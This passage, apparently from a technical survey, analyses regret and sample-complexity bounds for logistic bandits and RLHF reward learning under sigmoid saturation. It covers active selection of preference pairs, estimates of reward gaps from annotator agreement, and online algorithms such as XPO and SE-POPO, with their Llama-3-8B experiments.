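Here H is V with each past action weighted by its slope. The first part contains no κ and adds up to about d√T. The second part contains κ, but it multiplies the squared norm, and the squared norms add up to only d·log T. The regret is therefore d√T + κd², up to logarithmic factors. The κd² term is lower-order because it hardly grows with T, but it dominates until T exceeds about κ²d².

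Abeille and colleagues then found that a flat sigmoid can reduce the regret. Let κ* be the inverse slope at the best action. The learner eventually picks mostly actions close to the best one, where the slope is about 1/κ*. Keeping these slopes in the sum of the first parts replaces √T with √(T/κ*), so the leading term becomes d·√(T/κ*). Near a saturated best action, an error in reward barely changes the probability of a yes, so mistakes add little regret. Abeille and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound when the actions form a sphere and T is at least d²κ*.

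The lower-order term now depends on how often the learner picks so-called detrimental actions, which have a low reward and give little information. In the worst case the term is still κd². With only K detrimental actions it is about d² + dK, and when the actions fill the unit ball it is at most about d³. The next table gives values of the four bounds for the unit ball, with d = 10, κ = κ* = 1,000 and T = 100 million, ignoring constants, logarithms and powers of B.

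| Analysis | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filippi and colleagues | κd√T | 100 million |
| Faury and colleagues, first algorithm | √κ·d√T | 3.2 million |
| Faury and colleagues, second algorithm | d√T + κd² | 200,000 |
| Abeille and colleagues | d·sqrt(T/κ*) + d³ | 4,200 |

The first bound is useless in this example, since no learner can lose more than T.

These algorithms fit the MLE to the entire history in every round, so each round takes longer than the last. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same leading dependence on d, T and κ* while processing each observation only once. Its algorithm keeps a current estimate and a running slope-weighted matrix. It replaces the newest loss with a quadratic approximation and moves the estimate a short distance, so the time and memory per round stay constant. The tradeoff is a leading term that also grows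 like B², and a lower-order term of κd² that does not adapt to the shape of the action set. In the paper's simulations, a method based on the MLE had the lowest regret but took the most computation.

Improving the dependence on dimension can bring κ back into the leading term. *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (Bae and Lee, 2026) proves a regret of κ·sqrt(dT) + κ^2.5·d^2.5, up to logarithms, for learners that choose among K actions per round. Earlier algorithms with √d in the leading term needed the features to vary in every direction, an assumption this paper removes. But κ·sqrt(dT) is smaller than the d√T of Faury and colleagues only if κ is below √d. At κ = 22,000, that requires more than 480 million features.

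### Probability or reward?

The regret in these bandit results is a loss of probability, but the suboptimality of a language model's policy is a loss of reward. Near the best action, a loss of probability is about 1/κ* times the loss of reward. Converting an average probability loss of d/sqrt(κ*T) to reward therefore gives d·sqrt(κ*/T), with √κ* in the numerator instead of the denominator.

*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the one-pass method to reward models trained on comparisons. For a fixed dataset and linear rewards, it bounds the gap error by about sqrt(κd/n), a factor of √κ smaller than the bound in Lemma 3.1. Its suboptimality bound is √d times a coverage norm for the best policy, with each comparison weighted by the sigmoid's slope at the learned parameters. This bound has the same form as the Fisher-information bound, but a developer can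 compute its matrix without knowing θ*.

The one-pass analysis improves on the guarantee in Lemma 3.1, but this doesn't show that the MLE is a worse estimator. By the Fisher-information argument, the MLE has the same √κ dependence once n is large enough, whereas the one-pass bound holds at every sample size. However, the one-pass analysis uses a regularisation strength that grows with B and L, so the constant in its bound includes powers of both.

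Li and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta, using 4,096 features from its last layer. With 6,400 randomly chosen comparisons, the one-pass reward model predicted 69.0% of held-out preferences correctly and the MLE 69.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. Training took 1,456 seconds for the one-pass model and 4,876 for the MLE. In a run with 30,000 comparisons, the one-pass model was more accurate than the MLE, most clearly below 10,000 comparisons. Accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so these experiments can't show whether the method estimates large reward gaps better.

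Li and colleagues believe that the remaining √κ is necessary because they measure error in reward, but they do not prove a lower bound. A construction in *Learning What to Recommend* (Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2026) supports this view for learners that get yes-or-no feedback on one action at a time. The learner in that paper explores for T rounds and is judged only on the quality of the single action it then recommends.

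In the construction, every action has a reward between m − h and m + h, where m is large and h is small. Each of d unknown signs shifts the rewards slightly, and the best action matches all of them. Every answer comes from the same flat part of the sigmoid, with a slope of about 1/κ*, so each round reveals little whichever action the learner tries. If h is about d·sqrt(κ*/T), the learner gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong. Its recommendation then loses about h in reward, or h/κ* in probability, which is d/sqrt(κ*T). The argument requires T to be at least of order κ*d², so that h stays small. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that matches the bound on the probability loss up to logarithms, where κ appears only in a term that shrinks like T^(−3/4).

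The √κ* in the reward loss is therefore unavoidable when annotators give yes-or-no answers about these actions. This result may not extend to comparisons. If annotators compared the same actions with each other, no gap would exceed 2h, and every slope would be close to 1/4.

Even with yes-or-no answers, the difficulty disappears if the learner can try actions where the sigmoid is steeper. Liu and colleagues simulated a version of the construction with 128 actions whose rewards are near 4, where the slope is about 0.018. Their algorithms typically needed several thousand rounds to bring the loss in probability below 0.01. Liu and colleagues then added 14 actions with rewards near zero, which are poor recommendations but lie on the steep part of the sigmoid. The algorithms used many of their rounds on these actions, and in most runs they reached the same loss within a few hundred rounds.

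## Which pairs are worth labelling, and how large are reward gaps in practice?

A developer who can choose which pairs annotators see can also select pairs that fall on steeper parts of the sigmoid. The slope is largest when the two rewards are equal, but such pairs are not always the best ones to label.

### The most informative gap

Take a reward with a single weight θ > 0. A pair with feature difference x > 0 has reward gap z = θx, and its label has Fisher information x²σ'(θx) about θ. Multiplying by θ² gives the information about θ as a proportion of its size:

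z²σ'(z)

A longer x turns a given error in θ into a larger error in the gap, which is easier to detect. It also moves the pair onto a flatter part of the sigmoid. Since σ''(z) = −σ'(z)·tanh(z/2), the information peaks where

z·tanh(z/2) = 2

The solution is z ≈ 2.4, a gap at which the better response wins about 92% of the time. The last column of the table gives the number of labels needed for a standard error of 10% in θ.

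| Gap z | Better response wins | z²σ'(z) | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

The peak is broad. Any gap between about 1.1 and 4.5, where the better response wins 75% to 99% of the time, gives at least half the maximum.

This calculation applies to estimating the scale of the rewards, which is a different task from ordering two close responses. If each response has its own score, every pair has a feature difference of the same length, so the z² drops out and the usefulness of a comparison depends only on the slope σ'(z). This is why comparing a and b directly was so much more useful than comparing them with c.

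### Optimal design needs a guess at the answer

With d weights, let H be the total Fisher information of the labels collected so far. The larger the determinant of H, the smaller the volume of the confidence region for θ. A D-optimal design chooses pairs to maximise this determinant. One more label on a pair with difference x multiplies it by

1 + σ'(x·θ)·‖x‖²_(H⁻¹)

A pair is therefore worth labelling if earlier labels cover its direction poorly and its reward gap is small enough for the sigmoid to be steep. At a gap of 8, the slope is about 750 times smaller than at a tie, so ‖x‖² has to be larger by the same factor to compensate.

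Choosing the best pairs is difficult because the slope depends on θ, which the labels are meant to reveal. Overestimating the rewards is safer than underestimating them. Suppose the reward model has one weight, and a developer picks x to give a gap of 2.4 according to a guess at θ. If the guess is a quarter of the true value, the real gap is 9.6 and each label carries 1/70 of the maximum information. If the guess is four times too large, the real gap is 0.6 and each label still carries 1/5 of the maximum.

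Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) handle this in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by refitting θ after each label and using the current estimate to choose the next pair. They prove that the errors eventually have the same covariance as if the developer had known θ from the start. A first guess that is too low also tends to correct itself, because unanimous labels push the fitted weights up, so the next pairs chosen are closer in reward.

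Other methods leave out the slope and maximise the determinant of Σ, which amounts to assuming that every gap is zero, the largest possible underestimate. Since all slopes lie between γ and 1/4, such a design needs at most κ/4 times as many labels as one that includes the slopes to reach the same determinant. That factor is 2.4 if gaps are at most 2, and 5,500 if they can reach 10. In a simulation by Pangpang Liu and colleagues with five weights and 1,000 labels, the average error in the weights was 1.48 for a design with the slopes, 1.84 for one without them, and 3.30 for random selection.

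Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, leave out the slope, which loses little because they assume that features and weights have norm at most 1, so no gap exceeds 2. They focus on computation because a large pool of responses contains billions of possible comparisons. The Frank-Wolfe method builds a design by repeatedly adding the comparison that would raise the determinant fastest. They speed it up by searching only a random sample of candidates at each step. For pairwise labels, their bound on the average squared gap error is of order d²/n, with κ absorbed into the constant. They report needing about ten times fewer samples on Nectar, a dataset of ranked language-model responses.

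A neural network's features also change during training, so these methods often rely on a local approximation to the reward model, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) treat the last hidden layer's outputs as fixed features when they choose pairs, then retrain the whole reward model on the new labels.

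### Guarantees for active labelling

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, propose an algorithm, APO, that always asks about the pair with the most uncertain gap, measured by ‖x‖_(H⁻¹). With features of norm at most 1, they bound the suboptimality on the worst prompt by about

B^1.5 · d · sqrt(κ/n)

up to constants and logarithms. The number of labels therefore grows like κ, where an earlier active method needed κ². Like Li and colleagues, they believe that the remaining √κ is unavoidable when the loss is in reward, but they do not prove it.

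They prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, 9,999 of 10,000 prompts are alike and one is different, and every pair has a reward gap of 9.2. After 100 labels on random prompts, the learner has most likely never seen the unusual prompt and gets it wrong, losing 9.2 in reward. This loss is large only because they judge a policy by its worst prompt. Averaged over all prompts, it is less than 0.001.

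*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural rewards. Its algorithm chooses the prompt as APO does, then compares the response with the highest fitted reward against one that could plausibly be better. The bound shrinks like sqrt(d̃/n), where d̃ is an effective dimension, which improves on APO's dependence on dimension by about √d̃. But its confidence width is proportional to κ instead of √κ. The improvement also depends on treating the smallest eigenvalue of the chosen pairs' covariance as a constant. If feature differences have length at most 1, that eigenvalue is at most 1/d, so the improvement can disappear.

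*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that uncertainty about a gap is the wrong target if the goal is to order every pair correctly. A wide confidence interval does no harm if all of it lies above zero. The paper's greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

(width of the confidence interval on each side) − |estimated gap|

In one example, d pairs share no features, and one has a small reward gap ε while the rest have a gap of 1. Ordering every pair takes about d/ε² labels if we always label the pair whose gap is most uncertain, but about d + 1/ε² with the greedy rule. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. This difference matters less for choosing a policy, since getting the hardest pair wrong loses only 0.1 in reward.

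The paper's main guarantee covers a more elaborate algorithm that, unlike the greedy rule, starts with a warm-up of order κd² labels. For 100 weights, 100 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, the published formula gives more than 180 million warm-up labels, even if κ has its smallest possible value of 4.

These rules can allocate the same label budget very differently. Suppose two pairs have feature differences of equal length, share no features, and have reward gaps of 0.1 and 8. Once the estimates are accurate, the rules divide the labels as follows.

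| Rule | Share of labels on the gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Ask about the pair predicted closest to 50% | 100% |
| Design from *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | 90% |
| D-optimal design | 50% |
| Most uncertain gap (APO) | 0.1% |

APO puts nearly all its labels on the lopsided pair because each saturated label barely reduces the uncertainty about that pair's gap. (The version that Das and colleagues use in experiments leaves the slopes out of H and would split the labels evenly.) Even the design that targets ordering gives the lopsided pair a tenth of the labels. The number of labels it needs to order a pair is proportional to 1/(z²σ'(z)), so it treats pairs with very large gaps as hard to order. At a gap of 8 and a 5% chance of failure, its confidence interval excludes zero only after more than 1,300 labels, although a majority vote of three labels would be wrong only about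 one time in three million. This is one reason the paper's upper and lower bounds can differ by a factor of κ/8.

### Does active labelling save labels?

The largest reductions in labelling come from experiments with simulated labels. Das and colleagues trained reward models on film reviews written by GPT-2, using a sentiment classifier as the annotator. APO reached a higher accuracy with 5% of a pool of 5,000 comparisons than random selection did with 40%. The classifier always prefers the more positive text, however small the difference, so these labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model and the test provides little evidence about saturation.

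Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on three language models and two datasets, using an existing reward model as the annotator. D-optimal design with the slopes included performed best and varied least between runs. The rules it beat included the same design without slopes, choosing near ties, and choosing the largest predicted gaps. Smaller batches, with retraining after each one, also helped.

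The results with human preferences are less encouraging. Pangpang Liu and colleagues used several methods to choose 5,000 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people scored. They then used each reward model to pick the best of two to four responses and averaged the human scores of its picks. APO averaged 66.2, D-optimal design 68.4, and random selection 68.7. APO was also less accurate than random selection on all nine benchmark subsets. The only method that clearly beat random selection chose the pair and the annotator together, and it averaged 69.7.

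Choosing the right annotator for a pair makes the label more informative. Suppose an annotator with consistency β chooses as if every gap were β times as large. For a pair with gap Δ, the information in the label is then proportional to z²σ'(z) at z = βΔ. This is largest at z ≈ 2.4, so the best annotator has β ≈ 2.4/Δ. If the gap is 10, an annotator with β = 0.24 provides almost 100 times as much information as one with β = 1, because the less consistent annotator makes enough mistakes to reveal the size of the gap. The developer has to know β to choose annotators this way, and Pangpang Liu and colleagues estimate it from earlier labels.

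Other recent results are mixed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several methods on simulated control tasks. When crowd workers supplied the labels, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares the two at equal budgets in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, and concludes that random selection is hard to beat. But *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports significantly stronger reward models from actively chosen pairs than from pairs chosen by fixed heuristics, though its approach requires substantial computation.

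### Estimating gaps from agreement

How much a developer should worry about saturation depends on the gaps in real data. Annotator agreement offers one estimate. If two annotators label the same pair independently, they disagree with probability

2σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) = 2σ'(Δ)

The disagreement rate in a dataset is therefore twice its average slope, whatever the distribution of gaps.

InstructGPT's developers reported that their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that rate implies an average sigmoid slope of about 0.135, a little over half the maximum. If every pair had the same reward gap, that gap would be about 1.65.

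We can infer much less from this about the largest gap, because agreement measures only the average slope. The worst-case bounds depend on the smallest slope, which occurs at the largest gap. If the gaps were normally distributed, 73% agreement would imply a standard deviation of about 2.4, with about 4% of pairs having gaps above 5 and one in 30,000 having a gap above 10. But annotators would also agree 73% of the time if 54% of the pairs were exact ties and everyone agreed on the rest.

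Sun and colleagues simulate annotators who mislabel between 5% and 38% of pairs, a range they consider realistic for people. If every pair had the same reward gap, these error rates would correspond to gaps of 2.9 and 0.5.

Reward-model scores give another estimate of reward gaps. Das and colleagues used a reward model built on Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, to score single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They sorted about 17,300 pairs by the preferred response's score minus the other's.

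| Difference in score | Pairs | Share | Predicted win rate of the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 7,500 | 43% | up to 73% |
| 1 to 3 | 6,500 | 38% | 73% to 95% |
| above 3 | 3,300 | 19% | above 95% |

Both estimates suggest that most gaps in open-ended chat are moderate, many of them close to the most informative range.

Reward gaps are probably distributed differently for questions with one correct answer. Two correct responses may be nearly tied, and so may two wrong ones. A correct response should beat a wrong one almost every time, provided annotators can check the answer. If they make one mistake in 100 comparisons, the reward gap is 4.6, and if they make one in 1,000, it is 6.9. A dataset of such questions could contain many near ties and many saturated pairs, with few in between.

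None of these figures is a measurement of R, because other things also change the fitted gaps:

- **Careless labels.** If annotators click at random 2% of the time, no response can win more than 99% of its comparisons, so the estimated gap levels off at 4.6 however much better the response is.
- **Different tastes.** Suppose 70% of annotators prefer one response with a gap of 6, and the other 30% prefer the alternative just as strongly. The pooled win rate is 70%, which looks like a gap of 0.84, although every individual is nearly certain.
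- **Training.** As in the earlier example of unanimous labels, the fitted margins depend partly on the developer's settings, such as the regularisation. Features that cannot express what people care about also distort the margins.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

The Bradley-Terry model allows the two responses in a pair to answer different prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that pairing responses from different prompts increases the average reward gap if the rewards for each prompt are normally distributed. Annotators then label more pairs correctly.

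A larger reward gap makes a label more informative only up to a point. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt and the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 2, the average gap rises from 1.1 for responses to the same prompt to 2.5 for responses to different prompts, which is close to the most informative value. If gaps were already around 5, widening them would reduce the information from each label. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

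Their experiments are consistent with this. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and used an existing reward model as the annotator. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses, training on same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs improved it substantially. Cross-prompt pairs made little difference when they paired the best response with the worst. Shen and colleagues also found that cross-prompt pairs improved results under every selection rule they tested, most of all under the rule that chooses near ties. This is probably because near ties within a prompt are often near-duplicates, while near ties across prompts can have very different features.

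Cross-prompt pairs could also help with saturation. If a prompt has one good response and several poor ones, the good response can be compared with a good response to another prompt. However, some of the information from these pairs goes into learning the offset c(s), which determines how rewards compare between prompts but doesn't affect which response is best for any one prompt. These simulations also don't show whether people can sensibly compare a poem with a proof, because a reward model can score any two texts on a single scale.

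### Asking how strong the preference is

A saturated label shows only which response won. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, add information about how strongly annotators preferred it. Their method groups similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator, and ranks them by a signal of strength. It then trains the reward model so that stronger preferences have larger gaps. For two comparisons with fitted gaps u and v, where the first preference is stronger, the model maximises

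[e^u/(e^u + e^v + 1)] · σ(v)

With only one comparison in a group, this reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood.

The first factor can remain informative when both labels are saturated. If b's reward exceeds c's by 9 and a's exceeds c's by 8, the factor equals 0.73, which is also the probability that b beats a in a direct comparison. An annotator who could tell that b's win over c was clearer than a's would provide about as much information as one who compared a and b directly.

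In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested three signals on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences with four annotations per pair, and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Response time didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3 percentage points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs.

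Agreement is the least promising of these signals for large gaps, because it is computed from ordinary labels, which also saturate. All four annotators choose the same response 99.87% of the time at a gap of 8 and 99.95% of the time at a gap of 9.

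## Can an interactive learner avoid the exponential factor?

The active methods in the previous section pick pairs from a pool of existing responses. In online RLHF, the language model also writes new responses. Annotators compare them, the developer retrains the model on their preferences, and the model then writes the next batch. Such a learner can find good responses that no dataset contains and have them compared with each other. The hardest fixed datasets lack these comparisons. In February 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed an algorithm of this kind whose guarantee grows polynomially with the largest reward gap R, provided that win probabilities are linear in known features.

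### XPO and its fixed opponent

Their starting point was XPO (exploratory preference optimisation), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues. XPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the language model as its own reward model. If π is the current policy and π_ref is a fixed reference model, the fitted reward gap between responses a and b is

β·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β·log(π(b)/π_ref(b))

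where β > 0 controls how close the policy stays to the reference. DPO puts this gap into the logistic loss.

The simplest online version of DPO repeatedly draws both responses from the current policy, has them labelled and retrains. It can fail if the reference model rarely writes the best response. Xie and colleagues give an example with only two possible responses where, with constant probability, every policy from the first ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best regularised reward. At β = 0.01 that is about 134,000 rounds. This exponential arises because the learner never tries the better response in those rounds, not because the sigmoid saturates.

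XPO therefore explores deliberately. In each round, the current policy writes one response, the reference model writes the other, and an annotator picks the winner. The learner then minimises the DPO loss plus

α · (sum of log π over all the responses the reference model has written so far)

The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model already generates. It is also a form of optimism, because among rewards that fit the labels about equally well, it favours those under which the best policy would score highest.

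This removes the need for the reference model to cover the best policy, but the number of comparisons still grows like e^(4R). Xie and colleagues mention the exponential only in a footnote to their theorem, where they call it intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. The χPO paper makes the same claim, and neither paper proves it. Chen and colleagues describe the footnote both as an open question and as a conjecture that the factor might be unavoidable, but Xie and colleagues' May 2024 preprint does not list removing the factor among its directions for future work.

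A fixed opponent can lead to saturation once the policy improves. Xie and colleagues used one because they found that if both responses come from the current policy, the learner can stop exploring when β is small. Their proof allows any fixed opponent and some changing ones, such as a random choice among all the policies so far.

### A bonus on win probability

Chen and colleagues change both the bonus and the opponent. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, runs for K stages of T rounds each, where K is R rounded up.

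1. The reference model is the opponent in the first stage.
2. In each round, the current policy writes one response, the opponent writes the other, and an annotator picks the winner.
3. The learner refits the reward to the stage's labels with an exploration bonus, and the policy that is best under the new reward (with the usual penalty for leaving the reference) plays the next round.
4. At the end of the stage, a random choice among the stage's T policies becomes the next opponent. After the last stage, it is the final output.

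The refit in the third step maximises

log-likelihood of the labels + α·G(r)

where G(r) is the probability that the policy favoured by r would beat the opponent if r were the true reward. XPO and similar methods put the reward itself in the bonus. Suppose a new response has won every comparison so far against an opponent with reward 0. A bonus on reward makes the learner prefer the hypothesis that the response is worth 20 to the hypothesis that it is worth 10, although comparisons with this opponent can hardly tell the two apart. A bonus on win probability is nearly the same for both, so the learner is optimistic only about things that its labels can check.

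The guarantee for a single stage is also about win probabilities. The preference regret of a stage is the sum, over its rounds, of

P(best policy beats the opponent) − P(current policy beats the opponent)

Theorem 4.4 bounds this by order sqrt(d·T·log(N/δ)), up to logarithms and a term that vanishes for small β. Here N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is the number of features that determine the win probabilities. The bound does not contain R or κ.

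The proof works with errors in win probabilities, so it never divides by the slope. If a candidate reward predicts the wrong win probabilities, its total loss on the data exceeds that of the true reward by at least half the sum of its squared errors in those probabilities, minus 2·log(N/δ). A reward that fits the data well must therefore have predicted past win probabilities accurately. Optimism bounds the regret by the errors in the win probabilities of the next pairs. Because win probabilities are linear in d features, a reward that was accurate on past pairs can be badly wrong on new ones only about d times, up to logarithmic factors.

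The published theorem mistakenly sets the bonus weight α proportional to 1/√T. The log-likelihood is a sum over rounds, and the proof gives the stated bound only if α grows like √T.

### Turning win probability into reward

Preference regret alone says little about reward when the opponent is weak. In the earlier example of two responses 8 and 9 units above the opponent, losing a whole unit of reward lowers the win probability by only 0.0002. Lemma 4.1 identifies when the conversion is safe. Take a prompt with best response y*, let the learner write y and the opponent write y', and suppose that y is at most 1 unit better than y'. Then, for any R ≥ 1,

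r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y* beats y') − P(y beats y')]

The proof has three cases.

- **The best response wins easily.** Since y is at most 1 unit better than y', it beats y' at most 73% of the time. If y* beats y' more than 80% of the time, the two probabilities differ by at least 1/20. The right-hand side is then at least R, and no reward loss can be larger than that.
- **The learner's response does badly.** Since y* is at least as good as y', it wins at least half the time. If y wins less than 45% of the time, the probabilities again differ by at least 1/20.
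- **Neither of these holds.** Both probabilities are then between 45% and 80%, where the sigmoid's slope is at least 0.16. The reward loss is at most 1/0.16, or 6.25, times the difference in probability.

The factor of R comes from the first two cases, where the probabilities show that y is clearly worse than y* but not by how much. The constant 20 is larger than necessary. At R = 10, the reward loss is at most about 33 times the loss in probability, while the lemma allows 200 times.

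The lemma doesn't apply when y is more than 1 unit better than y'. But in that case the learner has already improved on its opponent by that much, so it can make the new policy its opponent and repeat the process.

### Why a weak opponent is still useful

A learner can't find the best response by comparing against a much weaker opponent, but it can easily find a better opponent. Suppose there is one prompt, the reference model's response has reward 0, and the best response has reward 10. Suppose also that each stage ends with the learner always writing the same response, whose win probability is 5 percentage points below that of the best response.

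| Stage | Opponent's reward | Best response wins | Learner wins | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.995% | 95.0% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 99.9% | 94.9% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 8.5 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 81.4% | 76.4% | 9.7 |

After four stages, the learner is within 0.3 units of the best reward. To get that close in one stage against the original opponent, its win probability would have to be within 0.0016 percentage points of the best, about 3,000 times closer than in each of the four stages. Average preference regret shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds, so the single stage would need roughly 10 million times as many rounds as one of the four.

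Real policies produce random responses, so the proof tracks probabilities. Let η be the average loss in win probability during a stage. Suppose that the opponent's response is within 8 units of the best and the learner's is not within 7. The learner's response is then at most 1 unit better than the opponent's, so the lemma applies, and the reward loss is more than 7. By the lemma, such cases have probability at most 20Rη. The proof uses only that the loss exceeds 1, so the same step works from 7 to 6 and so on. Each stage therefore brings the policy one unit closer to the best, while adding at most 20Rη to the probability that its response is not that close.

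After R − 1 stages, the opponent's response is within 1 unit of the best with probability at least 1 − 20R²η. In the last stage, the lemma covers these cases, and the others cost at most R each. The total reward loss is therefore of order R³η. Since η shrinks like sqrt(d·log(N/δ)/T), reaching a loss of ε takes a stage length T proportional to R⁶. There are about R stages, which gives Theorem 4.5. SE-POPO outputs a policy with suboptimality at most ε after order

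d·R⁷·log(N/δ)/ε²

comparisons, up to logarithms.

### How large must the rewards be for this to help?

R⁷ is always smaller than XPO's e^(4R), but this comparison is weak because XPO's exponent is larger than necessary for a fixed opponent. Under the assumptions of Theorem 4.4, we could also run a single long stage against the reference model and convert the result to a reward loss using the sigmoid's smallest slope. The reward loss is then at most κη, and the number of comparisons grows like κ², or e^(2R). The table compares this approach with the staged algorithm, using the constants from the proof. The entries in both columns multiply the same quantity, of order d·log(N/δ)/ε² up to logarithms.

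| R | One stage, fixed opponent | R stages, new opponent each time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22,600 | 22 million |
| 10 | 485 million | 3.3 billion |
| 15 | 11 trillion | 60 billion |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 470 billion |

The staged guarantee is better than the guarantee for a fixed opponent only when R is at least about 12, or about 9 with the sharper constant in the lemma. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee. In the four-stage example, one stage gained nearly 3 units, but only 1 would count in the proof.

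Theorem 4.5 also needs several assumptions. The most important is that every win probability is linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses:

P(a beats b) = θ·φ(s, a, b)

This differs from assuming a linear reward, where the win probability is the sigmoid of a linear function, which is not generally linear in the same features. Under the assumption made here, d may therefore include part of the exponential factor.

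The other conditions are milder. The true reward must be among the N candidates, and the learner must know R to set the number of stages. The learner must also solve the refitting problem exactly, which is hard for a neural network. β must shrink faster than 1/√T, and the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference model must be bounded. If each prompt has one best response, this divergence is the average over prompts of log(1/p), where p is that response's probability under the reference model. Even when p is one in a million, log(1/p) is only about 14.

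### Experiments with Llama-3-8B

Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO with XPO and iterative DPO, which retrains on a large new batch of comparisons in each iteration. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on example answers, ran three iterations, and used an existing reward model to label the comparisons. The same reward model scored the final policies on held-out prompts and on the prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. They also report AlpacaEval 2's official length-corrected win rate and scores on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark. Both use a different language model as the judge.

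| Method | Average reward, held-out prompts | Average reward, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | −2.33 | −0.02 | 36.1% | 8.28 |
| XPO | −2.09 | 0.60 | 38.2% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | −2.03 | 0.61 | 40.1% | 8.39 |

SE-POPO comes first in every column. Chen and colleagues describe the margins as large, but its lead over XPO is small. On the reward scale, it leads by 0.06 on held-out prompts, which corresponds to winning 51.5% of comparisons, and by 0.01 on the AlpacaEval prompts. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2 is larger, at 1.9 points, but Xie and colleagues warn that retraining with a different random seed can change win rates on such benchmarks by 3 to 4 points. Chen and colleagues also used AlpacaEval to choose the bonus weights for both XPO and SE-POPO, so it is not a held-out test. On nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO scored highest on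 four, XPO on three and DPO on two, mostly by less than a point.

These runs don't test the staged opponent, because both responses in a pair come from the latest model for all three methods. The methods differ only in the bonus, which is also simplified. Computing G(r) requires sampling new responses throughout training, which was too slow, so Chen and colleagues kept only the part that lowers the probability of responses already in the data. They prove that this changes G by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the theory still holds for small β. The simplified bonus seems to encourage slightly longer responses, averaging 2,358 characters on AlpacaEval against 2,257 for DPO.

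A separate test looks at the opponent directly. It uses iterative DPO without a bonus and changes only where the second response comes from.

| Second response from | Win rate over the initial model, iteration 2 | Average reward, iteration 2 | Win rate over the initial model, iteration 3 | Average reward, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 87.0% | −3.35 | 91.2% | −0.02 |
| Initial model | 86.8% | −4.09 | 89.4% | −2.63 |

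(The paper's table has the two rewards for iteration 3 the other way round. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the main results give −0.02 for iterative DPO with the latest model as opponent, and the discussion of the test fits only the order shown here.)

By the third iteration, the two policies differ by less than 2 percentage points in their win rate over the initial model but by 2.6 units in average reward. If every prompt had that gap, the better policy would win 93% of direct comparisons. Saturation would produce this pattern, because a policy trained against the initial model learns to beat it, and those wins then provide little information about further improvements. Saturation may not be the whole explanation, because using the latest model for both responses also provides twice as many responses from the current policy. The test also measures the effect of comparing against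 an outdated model in ordinary DPO, not the benefit of SE-POPO's stages.

### Is the result about preference regret or reward?

Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) say that this work avoids the exponential factor by using a different notion of regret, which compares win probabilities against a fixed opponent. Their description fits Theorem 4.4 but not Theorem 4.5, which bounds the loss in true reward and depends on replacing the opponent.

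Theorem 4.5 concerns only the final policy, whereas Zhang and colleagues add up the reward lost by both responses in every round. SE-POPO does poorly by that measure while it is learning, because an early opponent can lose up to R units of reward per round. A learner could run SE-POPO for a while and then use its final policy for all remaining rounds. With the best division of rounds, its regret would be polynomial in R but grow like T^(2/3), which is worse than the usual √T. So Zhang and colleagues are right that Theorem 4.5 did not settle whether a learner can have √T regret in reward without an exponential factor multiplying it.

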